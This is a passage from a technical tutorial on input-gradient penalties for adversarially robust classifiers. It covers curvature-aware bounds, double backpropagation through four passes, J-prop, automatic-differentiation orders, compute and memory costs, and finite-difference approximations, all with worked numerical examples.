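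A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the theorem predicts a gradient ℓ1 norm seven times as large. Vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks also grows with image size, because changing all d input values by ε gives an attack of ℓ2 size ε√d, and a fair comparison between image sizes must therefore let the ℓ2 limit grow too.

The theorem does not cover residual networks, and its assumptions no longer hold once training begins. Average pooling, which replaces blocks of values with their mean, also weakens the growth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence until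 it no longer held, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

The gradients on the training images shrank during training and stopped depending on image size, even without any defence, but the gradients on the test images grew. This complicates the case for any input-gradient penalty, which acts only on the training images.

### Plain against squared

The first-order estimate ε‖g‖∗ leads to an unsquared norm. Finlay and Oberman obtain the squared norm by replacing the strict limit on the size of the perturbation v with a penalty of ‖v‖²/(2δ) on the attacker's objective. Larger perturbations are allowed but penalised more heavily, and increasing δ weakens the penalty.

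Let r be the size of the perturbation, and let C be the largest curvature of the loss at any input. The loss can then rise by at most r‖g‖∗ + ½Cr², and the attacker's net gain is at most

r‖g‖∗ + ½Cr² − r²/(2δ)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best size, r = δ‖g‖∗/(1 − δC). Substituting it back gives the greatest net gain:

(λ/2)‖g‖∗², with λ = δ/(1 − δC)

L + (λ/2)‖g‖∗² is an upper bound on the loss after the best attack minus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Because of the factor of ½, this λ is twice the one in Ross and Doshi-Velez's objective for a gradient penalty of the same strength. The bound is finite only when δ is below 1/C. Otherwise, curvature can raise the loss at least as fast as the penalty on the perturbation grows.

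The formula holds for the two-input classifier. Under the ℓ2 norm, the curvature of its loss is at most ‖w‖²/4 = 6.25, so δ must stay below 0.16. For δ = 0.1, λ is 0.267 and the bound on the attacker's net gain at x = (0.4, 0.2) is 0.54. The best attack, found numerically, gains 0.47. Without the curvature, the bound would be 0.20, which is too low.

Finlay and Oberman remark that nobody needs to know δ or C, because λ absorbs both. But C depends on the weights and changes during training, so for a fixed λ, δ = λ/(1 + λC) changes too. The same λ protects against attacks with a smaller penalty on perturbation size when the network is smooth, and only against attacks with a larger penalty when it is sharply curved. Multiplying the weights by 25 raises C to 3,906, and with λ fixed at 0.267, δ falls from 0.1 to 0.00026.

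Finlay and Oberman's paper contains two incorrect formulas, and the 2021 journal version repeats both. The first gives the error of the linear estimate as ε²C. If C is the maximum curvature, the error should be ½ε²C, and only that value leads to their λ. The second gives the plain-norm objective for a strict limit of size δ as L + (1/δ)‖g‖∗, but the first-order argument gives L + δ‖g‖∗. Their version would make tiny attacks the most damaging. For the original weights and an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1, δ‖g‖₂ is 0.20 and the true rise in the loss is 0.23, while ‖g‖₂/δ is 20. This mistake does not affect their experiments, which use the squared norm.

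Other work confirms that the plain-norm weight should grow with the size of the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that averaging the clean loss with the loss on FGSM images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, is to first order the same as adding (ε/2)‖g‖₁. The half comes from the averaging. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who use the plain ℓ1 norm on ImageNet, minimise

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖g‖₁

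with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts a change in pixel values into the rescaled units that the network receives. Relative to the loss, this penalty is 1.5 times what the first-order estimate prescribes.

The plain and squared forms differ most where the gradient is already small. The derivative of λ‖g‖₂ with respect to g is λg/‖g‖₂, which has length λ for any nonzero g. The derivative of λ‖g‖₂² is 2λg, which shrinks along with g. If two training points have gradient norms of 2 and 0.01, the derivative of the plain penalty has the same length at both, while the derivative of the squared penalty is 200 times longer at the first. The mean of the squared norms equals the square of the mean norm plus the variance of the norms, so the squared form also penalises variation in the norm between training points.

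The ℓ1 norm applies constant pressure to each pixel's gradient entry separately, so it tends to drive individual entries to exactly zero. Squaring the norm makes that pressure proportional to ‖g‖₁, so it weakens as the gradient shrinks.

The unsquared ℓ2 norm is not differentiable at g = 0, where the formula for its gradient, g/‖g‖₂, becomes 0/0, so an implementation must define a value there. Finlay and Oberman use the same direction g/‖g‖₂ in their approximation of the penalty and set it to zero when g = 0.

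Penalising the plain norm does not correct the rescaled classifier, even though the norm's gradient with respect to g has constant size. Training adjusts the weights, and g responds to them only weakly when the prediction error is tiny. At w = (3, −4), the norm of g rises at a rate of 1.5 as the factor s grows. At 25 times those weights, the rate is −0.002, so even the plain penalty pushes s higher.

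### Weighting pixels by the attacks

An ordinary norm treats all pixels alike and ignores how attackers combine them. Roth and colleagues replace the squared ℓ2 norm with

½ gᵀΣg

where Σ is a d × d matrix that holds the average product of the changes to each pair of pixels, taken over many adversarial perturbations. If ξ is a random perturbation with these statistics, gᵀΣg is the average of (g·ξ)², the squared first-order change in the loss.

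They derive the formula by extending Bishop's argument to correlated noise, where the second-derivative terms again cancel on average for an ideal classifier. When the noise is independent with the same variance at every pixel, Σ is that variance times the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the ordinary squared ℓ2 penalty.

In the two-input classifier with the original weights, gᵀΣg is 0.040 if the inputs move by ±0.1 independently. If they move in opposite directions, as they do under the worst attack on this classifier, it is 0.079, which is exactly (0.1‖g‖₁)². If they move in the same direction, it is 0.0016. The weighted penalty therefore becomes the squared ℓ1 penalty when Σ describes the FGSM step for the example whose gradient is penalised. Roth and colleagues average over many images, so their Σ captures only the patterns common to attacks on different images.

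They update Σ throughout training as a running average. On CIFAR-10 the full matrix has about 9.4 million entries, so they store the correlation as a function of the distance between two pixels.

The weighting made little difference against standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, the correlations in FGSM and PGD perturbations faded within a short distance, much faster than those in the photographs, so Σ was close to a multiple of the identity. On MNIST, accuracy under a PGD attack of size 32/255 was 89.5% with the weighted penalty and 90.0% with the ordinary one.

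The weighting did help against noise with long-range correlations. Roth and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations per CIFAR-10 image, with the same correlations as the training images, and scored the network on the worst one. Accuracy was 65.8% with the weighted penalty and 48.7% with the ordinary penalty, only slightly above the 46.5% of an undefended network. Training on such noise gave 57.9%. They seem to have matched Σ to the noise in these tests, which is the most favourable case for their method, and random noise is a weak attack.

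### Three conditions for robustness

No choice of norm removes the difficulty with the rescaled classifier. Finlay and Oberman work out what a network needs besides a small gradient. Let ℓ₀ be a threshold such that the classifier is certainly correct whenever its loss is below ℓ₀. For cross-entropy, ℓ₀ = log 2 ≈ 0.693 works, since the true class then has more than half of the probability. The loss can rise by at most ε‖g‖∗ + ω(ε), with ω(ε) the linearization error as before, so no attack of size ε can succeed if

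(ℓ₀ − L(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖∗ ≥ ε

This inequality is easier to satisfy when the gap between the loss and the threshold is large and the gradient and linearization error are small.

For the weights (3, −4) and x = (0.4, 0.2), the gap is 0.693 − 0.513 = 0.180 and the ℓ1 norm of g is 2.81. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the curvature of the loss limits ω(ε) to 6.125ε², so the inequality holds up to ε = 0.0570. The prediction flips at 0.0571. Multiplying the weights by 25 raises the gap to 0.693 and makes the gradient almost vanish. Both changes would enlarge the guarantee on their own, but the limit on ω(ε) becomes 625 times as large. The guarantee therefore shrinks to 0.013, although the true distance to the decision boundary has not changed.

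Finlay and Oberman use a different loss for this bound, the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output of the correct class. This loss is negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong, so the threshold is zero. For the score of the two-input classifier, the bound is 0.4/7 = 0.0571 with the original weights and 10/175 = 0.0571 with the rescaled ones. The two values match because multiplying the weights by 25 multiplies both the gap and the gradient by 25. The score is linear in the input, so there is no linearization error.

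They also apply the conditions to defensive distillation. A high softmax temperature makes the gradients small, but it also pushes the class probabilities towards equality, which closes the gap between them. As the temperature approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the steepest gradient in the input space grows without limit.

Ordinary training already widens the gap, and the penalty shrinks the gradient, but nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a realistic network. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by fitting an extreme value distribution to the largest errors in random samples, so the bound is a heuristic rather than a guarantee. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with a squared ℓ1 penalty, the estimated upper bound on the error rate at ε = 8/255 was 55.3%, but their attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%.

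## How training differentiates the penalty

Because g is itself the result of a backward pass, training has to differentiate a second time to get the derivative of the penalty with respect to every weight and bias. The steps are easiest to follow for half the squared norm,

P = ½‖g‖²

because its derivative carries no factor of 2. The objective L + λ‖g‖² is L + 2λP.

### The mixed second derivative

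A parameter θⱼ affects P only through the entries of g, so the chain rule gives

∂P/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ gᵢ · ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂²L/∂θⱼ∂xᵢ) gᵢ

The second derivatives in this sum form a matrix M, with one row per parameter and one column per input value. M is the mixed second derivative of the loss, because each entry differentiates once with respect to a parameter and once with respect to the input. In matrix notation,

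∇θP = M g

M is far too big to compute. The MNIST network of Varga and colleagues has 61,706 parameters and 784 input pixels, so M has 48 million entries. Their CIFAR-10 network has about 2.5 million parameters and 3,072 input values, so M has about 7.7 billion entries, which would take up about 31 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. Every training image also has its own M, which changes whenever the weights do.

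Training needs only the product of M with one vector, and two formulas give that product directly. For any fixed vector v,

M v = ∇θ(g·v)

M v = d/dr ∇θL(x + r v), at r = 0

In the first formula, g·v is a single number, so one backpropagation pass gives its derivatives with respect to all the parameters. In the second, M v is the rate at which the ordinary parameter gradient changes as the input moves along v. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* derives the second formula from the first by swapping the order of the two differentiations, which is valid wherever the second derivatives are continuous.

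Setting v = g gives the derivative of P, provided the program treats v as a constant. Differentiating both factors of g·g would instead give 2M g, the derivative of ‖g‖².

### Four passes through a layered network

Double backpropagation computes M g layer by layer. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* derives the rules for a very general class of networks. For fully connected layers, the rules reduce to matrix products. Layer j has a weight matrix Wⱼ, a bias vector bⱼ, a vector of summed inputs sⱼ and an output vector oⱼ. The activation function φ acts on each neuron separately and has first derivative φ′ and second derivative φ″. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication.

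The forward pass starts from o₀ = x and computes, for each layer from the first to the last,

sⱼ = Wⱼ oⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ

oⱼ = φ(sⱼ)

The last layer N has no φ, so its summed inputs s_N are the logits, and q is the vector of softmax probabilities. The program stores every sⱼ and oⱼ, as in ordinary training.

The backward pass computes the derivatives of the loss, aⱼ = ∂L/∂sⱼ and eⱼ = ∂L/∂oⱼ. With cross-entropy and the target vector t, it starts from a_N = q − t and works down:

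eⱼ₋₁ = Wⱼᵀ aⱼ

aⱼ₋₁ = φ′(sⱼ₋₁) ⊙ eⱼ₋₁

The backward pass ends at the input, where e₀ is the input gradient g. It also gives the ordinary parameter gradients, aⱼoⱼ₋₁ᵀ for the weights and aⱼ for the biases. Double backpropagation has to keep aⱼ and eⱼ, which ordinary training can discard as soon as it has finished with a layer.

The third pass runs backward through the backward pass, and so from the input to the output. It finds out how P responds to each quantity that the backward pass computed. Suppose a₁ changes by a small amount Δ. Then g changes by W₁ᵀΔ, and P changes by g·(W₁ᵀΔ), which equals (W₁g)·Δ. The derivative of P with respect to a₁ is therefore W₁g. The transpose has turned back into the original matrix, so the pass looks like a forward pass that starts from g:

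ȯ₀ = g

ṡⱼ = Wⱼ ȯⱼ₋₁

ȯⱼ = φ′(sⱼ) ⊙ ṡⱼ

Here ṡⱼ is the derivative of P with respect to aⱼ, and ȯⱼ is the derivative of P with respect to eⱼ. The biases drop out, and multiplication by the stored slopes replaces the activation function.

The dotted quantities are also rates of change. If the input x moves along g at unit rate, sⱼ changes at the rate ṡⱼ and oⱼ at the rate ȯⱼ, because a change in the input spreads upward through the same multiplications. The third pass therefore computes a derivative of P and also how the whole network responds as the input starts to move along g.

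The fourth pass runs backward through the forward pass, from the output to the input, and computes ȧⱼ = ∂P/∂sⱼ and ėⱼ = ∂P/∂oⱼ. It starts from the slope of the softmax function,

ȧ_N = q ⊙ ṡ_N − (q·ṡ_N) q

and continues with

ėⱼ₋₁ = Wⱼᵀ ȧⱼ

ȧⱼ₋₁ = φ′(sⱼ₋₁) ⊙ ėⱼ₋₁ + φ″(sⱼ₋₁) ⊙ ṡⱼ₋₁ ⊙ eⱼ₋₁

The activation's second derivative appears only in the last term. The backward pass multiplied eⱼ₋₁ by the slope φ′(sⱼ₋₁), and that slope depends on sⱼ₋₁, so changing a neuron's summed input changes g even if everything above the neuron stays the same. For ReLU, φ″ is zero wherever it exists, so the term disappears.

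The derivatives of P for each layer are then

∂P/∂Wⱼ = ȧⱼ oⱼ₋₁ᵀ + aⱼ ȯⱼ₋₁ᵀ

∂P/∂bⱼ = ȧⱼ

The formula for ∂P/∂Wⱼ is the rate of change of the ordinary weight gradient, aⱼoⱼ₋₁ᵀ, by the product rule. The first term comes from the weight's use in the forward pass and the second from its use in the backward pass. The program can accumulate the second term, aⱼȯⱼ₋₁ᵀ, during the third pass and then delete aⱼ and ȯⱼ₋₁. In the fourth pass it reads the stored sⱼ, oⱼ, eⱼ and ṡⱼ, and the only other values it holds are the current layer's ȧⱼ and ėⱼ.

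For a convolutional layer, a convolution replaces multiplication by Wⱼ, and the transposed convolution replaces multiplication by Wⱼᵀ. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* proves that the library routine that normally computes a layer's weight gradient also computes both contributions to ∂P/∂Wⱼ. Apart from evaluating φ″, double backpropagation uses only operations already used in ordinary training.

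When the penalty is on the loss gradient, the aⱼ from its backward pass can also be used to compute the ordinary weight gradient, so one backward pass covers both. A penalty on the gradient of some other function, such as the random-logit penalty of Varga and colleagues, starts its backward pass from a different vector, so the loss needs a separate backward pass. If that function is a fixed combination of logits, though, the starting vector is constant, so ȧ_N is zero and the softmax term vanishes.

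### One hidden neuron

A network with a single tanh neuron shows how much the φ″ term can matter. It has input x = 0.5, hidden weight w₁ = 2, output weight w₂ = 2, and no biases. The logistic function converts its single output score into p, the probability of the true label, which is 1. The starting values are then a₂ = p − 1 and ȧ₂ = p(1 − p)ṡ₂.

| Pass | Hidden neuron | Output score |
|---|---|---|
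| Forward | s₁ = 1, o₁ = 0.762 | s₂ = 1.523, p = 0.821 |
| Backward to the input | e₁ = −0.358, a₁ = −0.150, then g = −0.301 | a₂ = −0.179 |
| Backward through the backward pass | ṡ₁ = −0.601, ȯ₁ = −0.253 | ṡ₂ = −0.505 |
| Backward through the forward pass | ė₁ = −0.148, ȧ₁ = −0.200 | ȧ₂ = −0.074 |

The derivative of P with respect to w₁ is ȧ₁x + a₁g = −0.100 + 0.045 = −0.055. This matches a direct calculation, in which raising w₁ from 2 to 2.01 lowers P from 0.04521 to 0.04466.

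At s₁ = 1 the tanh function has a slope of 0.420 and a second derivative of −0.640. The φ″ term contributes −0.138 of the −0.200 in ȧ₁. Without it, the derivative with respect to w₁ would be +0.014, which has the wrong sign. Gradient descent on P would then lower w₁, even though raising w₁ makes the input gradient smaller by pushing the neuron towards saturation. The φ″ term carries that effect into the parameter gradient, which is also how gradient descent could find the saturated solutions that worried critics of the penalty.

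### In an automatic-differentiation framework

An automatic-differentiation framework records the operations a program carries out, in a structure called a computational graph, and applies the chain rule to the record. It can run all four passes from a few lines of code:

```
losses    = cross_entropy(network(x, params), labels)
g         = gradient(sum(losses), wrt = x, keep_graph = True)
penalties = sum_over_pixels(g * g)
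objective = mean(losses + lam * penalties)
update    = gradient(objective, wrt = params)
```

The first line runs the forward pass, and the second runs the backward pass to the input. The last line runs both remaining passes and computes the ordinary parameter gradient.

Frameworks normally record the forward pass but not the backward pass, because ordinary training never differentiates g. Setting `keep_graph = True` records the backward pass as well. In PyTorch, this setting is called `create_graph` and is off by default. With it off, g is an array of numbers with no recorded link to the parameters. PyTorch also frees the forward graph after computing g, so the last line usually stops with an error. Keeping only the forward graph, with the separate `retain_graph` option, removes the error, but the program then prints a plausible penalty while training exactly as if λ were zero.

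JAX, another common library, needs no special setting to differentiate a gradient. Its guide to differentiation, *The Autodiff Cookbook*, explains that `grad` takes a function and returns a new function that computes the original function's gradient, so a program can apply `grad` again to the result.

The second line of the code uses the sum of the losses over a batch of images. Each image's loss depends only on its own pixels, so the part of g for each image is that image's own input gradient. Averaging over a batch of B images instead would divide every input gradient by B and every squared norm by B². Batch normalization is an exception because it makes each image's output depend on the others in the batch, so the part of g for one image also includes its effect on the other images' losses.

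Custom operations can also cause trouble. PyTorch's *Double Backward with Custom Functions* warns that a function that supports one backward pass may not support a second. The programmer who writes a new operation's backward rule has to make sure that the framework can differentiate that rule.

### The parameter gradient by hand

The first section worked out the first two passes for the two-input classifier with w = (3, −4), x = (0.4, 0.3) and true label 1. They give p = 0.5, a = p − 1 = −0.5 and g = a w = (−1.5, 2). The classifier's only layer is the output, so the other two passes take one line each:

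backward through the backward pass: ṡ = w·g = −4.5 − 8 = −12.5

backward through the forward pass: ȧ = p(1 − p) ṡ = 0.25 × (−12.5) = −3.125

The two contributions to the parameter gradient are

a g = −0.5 × (−1.5, 2) = (0.75, −1)

ȧ x = −3.125 × (0.4, 0.3) = (−1.25, −0.9375)

and their sum is ∇θP = (−0.5, −1.9375).

In this example, M is small enough to write out in full. Differentiating the ordinary parameter gradient −(1 − p)x with respect to x gives −(1 − p) times the identity matrix plus p(1 − p) x wᵀ, so the rows of M are (−0.2, −0.4) and (0.225, −0.8). Multiplying M by g gives −0.2 × (−1.5) − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5 and 0.225 × (−1.5) − 0.8 × 2 = −1.9375, the same values as before.

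One contribution, (0.75, −1), is a quarter of w, so subtracting it in gradient descent shrinks both weights towards zero, much as weight decay would. The other, (−1.25, −0.9375), points opposite to x, so subtracting it raises the score. This makes the classifier more confident in the correct label, which reduces the prediction error that multiplies w in g. The first weight increases from 3 because the 1.25 increase from the second contribution outweighs the 0.75 decrease from the first. Both contributions move the second weight from −4 towards zero. A step of 0.01 moves the weights to (3.005, −3.981) and lowers ‖g‖² from 6.25 to 6.17.

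The result can also be checked without differentiating g at all. At the original input, the ordinary parameter gradient is (−0.2, −0.15). Move the input along g by a small amount r, to x + r g, compute the ordinary parameter gradient there, subtract (−0.2, −0.15) and divide by r:

| r | x + r g | Ordinary parameter gradient | Change divided by r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.385, 0.32) | (−0.20452, −0.16999) | (−0.452, −1.999) |
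| 0.001 | (0.3985, 0.302) | (−0.20050, −0.15194) | (−0.495, −1.944) |
| 0.0001 | (0.39985, 0.3002) | (−0.20005, −0.15019) | (−0.4995, −1.9381) |

The last column approaches (−0.5, −1.9375), and the error shrinks in proportion to r.

Using a different norm changes only the vector that starts the third pass, not the matrix M. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms* gives this vector as the derivative of the norm term with respect to g, evaluated at the current g.

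| Penalty | Starting vector | Parameter gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ½‖g‖₂² | g = (−1.5, 2) | (−0.5, −1.9375) |
| ‖g‖₂ | g/‖g‖₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, −0.775) |
| ‖g‖₁ | sign(g) = (−1, 1) | (−0.2, −1.025) |
| ½‖g‖₁² | ‖g‖₁ sign(g) = (−3.5, 3.5) | (−0.7, −3.5875) |

For the ℓ1 norm, the starting vector is the direction of the FGSM step. The derivative of an ℓ1 penalty is therefore the rate at which the ordinary parameter gradient changes as the input starts to move towards its FGSM example. For the penalty of Roth and colleagues, ½gᵀΣg, the starting vector is Σg if training holds Σ fixed.

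### Hessian-vector products

The check by moving the input is the basis of an older technique. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, dealt with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of weights. Many optimization methods need the product of H with a vector v, but for a network with n weights, H has n² entries. The product is the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the weights move along v:

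H v = d/dr ∇θL(θ + r v), at r = 0

A small but finite r gives a quick approximation of H v, but r is hard to choose because a large value leaves a large error and a small one loses precision when the computer subtracts two nearly identical gradients. Pearlmutter avoided this choice by differentiating every backpropagation equation with respect to r. This gives a second set of equations, one for each quantity in the original computation, that computes H v exactly in about the time of one more gradient calculation.

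Pearlmutter's equations for the backward pass contain the same φ″ term as the fourth pass of double backpropagation. Pearlmutter's forward equations have an extra term at every layer because every weight changes, whereas for M g the weights stay fixed and the change enters only at the input. Pearlmutter's method can handle both cases if it counts the input values as additional parameters. It then takes a vector with zeros for the weights and g for the pixels, and the weight entries of the result are M g.

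The part of the gradient for the pixels is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input, multiplied by g. Double backpropagation could compute it as ė₀ with one more matrix product in the fourth pass, but training doesn't need it and can skip that step. ė₀ does give the curvature of the loss along g. In the two-input example, ė₀ = −3.125 × (3, −4) = (−9.375, 12.5), so the curvature is g·ė₀/‖g‖² = 39.06/6.25 = 6.25. For an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1, the first-order estimate of the rise in the loss was 0.25. Adding half the curvature times 0.1² gives 0.281, which matches the true rise to three decimal places.

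Paul Werbos had found the same algorithm for H v in 1988 by backpropagating through the number v·∇θL. Pearlmutter calls the two derivations dual because Werbos's runs through the equations in the opposite direction. The two formulas for M v are related in the same way, which is why the dotted quantities have two meanings.

### J-prop

In 1999, Flake and Pearlmutter moved the technique from the weights to the input. Their algorithm, J-prop, trains a model whose Jacobian J should have particular properties. It computes the exact weight gradient of either of two functions,

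½‖Jᵀu − a‖²

½‖Jv − b‖²

where u, v, a and b are vectors that the user chooses. As in Pearlmutter's method, they apply a differential operator to every equation of the network, but the operator now measures the rate of change as the input moves along v.

For the first function, J-prop runs the network forward and then runs an ordinary backward pass starting from u, which gives Jᵀu. It sets v = Jᵀu − a, pushes v forward through the differentiated equations, and then runs the differentiated backward equations. The order changes for the second function because u is now Jv − b, which can be computed only after v has been pushed through the network. Tangent Prop is the case of the second function in which v is a tangent vector and b is zero.

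Double backpropagation is the case of the first function in which the model's output is the loss, so the Jacobian has a single row, gᵀ. With u = 1 and a = 0, the function becomes ½‖g‖², v becomes g, and the steps of J-prop are the four passes. Flake and Pearlmutter state that this takes a constant multiple of the time for an ordinary gradient, since each differentiated pass takes nearly the same time as the pass it comes from.

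The loss has to be part of the model for this to work. If a user instead took the score as the output and set u to the current prediction error, −0.5 in the two-input example, J-prop would treat u as a constant and return (0.75, −1). This leaves out the effect of the weights on the prediction error. The correct answer is (−0.5, −1.9375), so the first component would have the wrong sign.

Flake and Pearlmutter demonstrated J-prop on a network with ten hidden tanh neurons. They trained it on 100 points between −1 and 1, giving it only the derivative of the target function sin(3x) + ½ sin(10x) at each point. After about 100 iterations, the network matched the derivative very closely but fit the function itself poorly. This mismatch was expected, because derivatives determine a function only up to an added constant. The result confirms that the algorithm can train the derivatives without the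 ordinary loss.

### The order of differentiation in modern libraries

Automatic-differentiation libraries offer reverse mode, which is backpropagation, and forward mode. Forward mode computes each value's rate of change along with the value itself, so unlike reverse mode, it doesn't need to store anything for a later pass. It suits M g because this product is a rate of change along only one direction.

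The code shown earlier uses reverse mode twice, an order that programmers call reverse-over-reverse. J-prop corresponds to forward-over-reverse, which applies forward mode to the ordinary parameter gradient:

```
g      = gradient(loss, wrt = x)
rate   = forward_derivative(x -> gradient(loss, wrt = params), at = x, along = g)
update = gradient(loss, wrt = params) + 2 * lam * rate
```

In this version g is an array of numbers, so the program doesn't need to keep the first backward pass in a graph. Multiplying the derivative of P by 2λ gives the derivative of λ‖g‖². Library code written this way usually repeats the forward and backward passes, because it needs g before it can start the forward-mode calculation, and forward mode recomputes the ordinary values along with their rates of change.

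An article on ICLR's blog track sets out a third order, reverse-over-forward, alongside the other two, with hand-written code for a small network. For the penalty, forward mode computes the single number g·v, the rate at which the loss changes as the input moves along a vector v held fixed at g. One backward pass through this forward-mode calculation then gives M g.

All three orders of differentiation give the same result but store different intermediate values. Reverse-over-reverse keeps those from both the forward and backward passes, whereas forward-over-reverse keeps only those from the forward pass.

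Libraries do not necessarily use the better order. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, studied meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts the settings of an inner one. The outer updates require multiplying a vector by a mixed second derivative of the inner loss, taken with respect to the inner model's parameters and the outer settings. Every open-source implementation they checked computed this product by reverse-over-reverse. Because the mixed derivative is the same whichever variable is differentiated first, they could transpose the product and use forward-over-reverse, which cut memory use more than tenfold in some set-ups. The compilers in their benchmarks did not make this change automatically. Kemaev and colleagues still recommend trying all three orders, because the fastest depends on the model, the hardware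 and the library.

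## Time, memory and finite-difference substitutes

Double backpropagation computes the gradient of the penalty exactly, but it needs four passes through the network instead of the two in ordinary training. This roughly doubles the time per batch on a small network, and the slowdown can be much worse on larger ones. Several groups have therefore replaced the exact calculation with a finite-difference penalty, which compares the loss at x with the loss a short step away.

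### Counting operations

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* estimates running time by counting linear operations, which take up most of it. These are multiplications by a weight matrix or its transpose, or convolutions in a convolutional network. Ordinary training of an N-layer network uses 2N − 1 of them, with N in the forward pass and N − 1 in the backward pass, which can stop one step short of the input gradient.

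With a penalty on the loss gradient, the first three passes use N operations each. The last uses N − 1, because training does not need ė₀. The total is 4N − 1, and the ratio to ordinary training is

(4N − 1)/(2N − 1) = 2 + 1/(2N − 1)

This is 2.14 for a network of four layers and 2.01 for one of 50.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the penalty increased the training time per batch "by a factor of slightly more than 2" in a convolutional network with four weight layers. FGSM adversarial training increased it by a factor closer to 3. That method needs a forward and a backward pass to create the altered images, another forward pass on those images, and a backward pass for each of the two losses. For N layers, this takes 5N − 2 operations, which at four layers is 2.57 times as many as ordinary training. Ross and Doshi-Velez's training curves also suggest that networks with the penalty may take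 longer to converge, which would increase the total training time.

If the penalty is on the gradient of a function other than the loss, such as one class probability, *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* again gives 5N − 2, because the loss needs a separate backward pass of N − 1 operations. A program can avoid these extra operations because the loss's backward pass and the fourth pass of double backpropagation apply the same multiplications from the output down. It can add their vectors at each layer and carry the sum down once. An automatic-differentiation framework does this when one call computes the gradient of the whole objective, which brings the count back to 4N − 1.

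Penalising every class output separately takes much more computation. For ten classes and 34 layers, the penalty alone takes 1,044 operations if the program treats each class independently, compared with 67 for ordinary training. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* shows that in ReLU networks the fourth pass is linear in its starting vector, because φ″ is zero, so the program can add up the ten starting vectors and run that pass once. This cuts the count to 747 and needs about as much memory as a single double backpropagation.

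### Memory and missing second derivatives

Keeping the backward values aⱼ for the third pass roughly doubles the memory used by each layer of a ReLU network. For example, a convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values produces 8.4 million numbers for a batch of 128 images, or 34 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The penalty needs another 34 megabytes for that layer. A batch that nearly fills the graphics card's memory in ordinary training will therefore not fit with the penalty.

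Generative adversarial networks have the same overhead when they use the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues, which pushes a gradient's norm towards 1 instead of 0. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that the penalty requires retaining the computational graph through the gradient norm, but still applies the exact penalty at every discriminator update.

Forward-over-reverse differentiation avoids storing the backward pass, but large models often rely on specialised code that does not support it. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) reports that PyTorch's forward mode did not work with FSDP, which splits a model's parameters across several GPUs, or natively with FlashAttention-2, a memory-saving routine for transformer attention layers. The paper's implementation used custom attention code and layers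 rebuilt to carry derivatives alongside ordinary values. It needed forward mode only through the forward pass, whereas an input-gradient penalty would also need it through the backward pass.

Exact differentiation also fails if any operation in the network has no rule for its second derivative. Ross and Doshi-Velez listed this as a weakness of the method in 2017. PyTorch, for example, cannot differentiate twice through the fast recurrent layers in Nvidia's cuDNN library, so users have to switch to a slower implementation.

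### The finite-difference penalty

Finlay and Oberman avoid second derivatives by measuring the slope of the loss directly. For the squared ℓ2 penalty, each training step works as follows:

```
losses    = cross_entropy(network(x, params), labels)
g         = gradient(sum(losses), wrt = x)
u         = constant(g / length(g))
moved     = cross_entropy(network(x + h * u, params), labels)
slopes    = (moved - losses) / h
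objective = mean(losses + lam * slopes^2)
update    = gradient(objective, wrt = params)
```

The first two lines compute the input gradient g. The third scales it to length 1 and detaches it, giving a fixed vector u. The program then evaluates the loss a distance h away along u, usually with h = 0.01, and divides the increase in loss by h to get D, which approximates the ℓ2 norm of g. The last line is ordinary backpropagation through both loss evaluations. In PyTorch, the second line has to keep the forward graph but doesn't need to build a graph of the backward pass.

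Detaching u loses almost no accuracy. The norm of g equals g·u, and u always has length 1, so any small change in u is perpendicular to g and leaves g·u unchanged to first order.

In the two-input classifier with w = (3, −4) and x = (0.4, 0.3), the input gradient g is (−1.5, 2) and its unit vector u is (−0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.01 along u moves the input to (0.394, 0.308) and raises the loss from 0.6931 to 0.7185. The finite-difference slope D is therefore 2.53, and D² is 6.41, compared with an exact squared gradient norm of 6.25. When the penalty is half the squared norm, its parameter gradient is (−0.487, −1.987) by finite differences and (−0.5, −1.9375) by double backpropagation.

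Finlay and Oberman's objective contains (λ/2)‖g‖², but their algorithm adds λD² without the factor of ½. Taken literally, λ = 1 in the algorithm corresponds to λ = 2 in the objective.

The version for ℓ∞ attacks has a larger discrepancy. It sets u = sign(g)/√d, where d is the input dimension, so that u again has length 1. The slope is then approximately ‖g‖₁/√d, and the penalty is

λ‖g‖₁²/d

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so a λ of 1 in this version corresponds to a λ of about 0.0003 on the squared ℓ1 norm itself. This λ is not comparable with the λ in the theory or in other papers. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, ‖g‖₁²/d is about 0.64‖g‖₂², so this penalty is close in strength to a squared ℓ2 penalty with the same λ.

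Dividing by √d also makes the step tiny. With h = 0.01 and pixel values between 0 and 1, each pixel moves by 0.00018, about a twentieth of one brightness level. Training in the standard 16-bit format would lose much of this change, because its numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart.

### What the approximation error does

The finite difference differs from the true slope because the loss is curved. Using the linearization error ω from the robustness bound,

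D ≤ ‖g‖₂ + ω(h)/h

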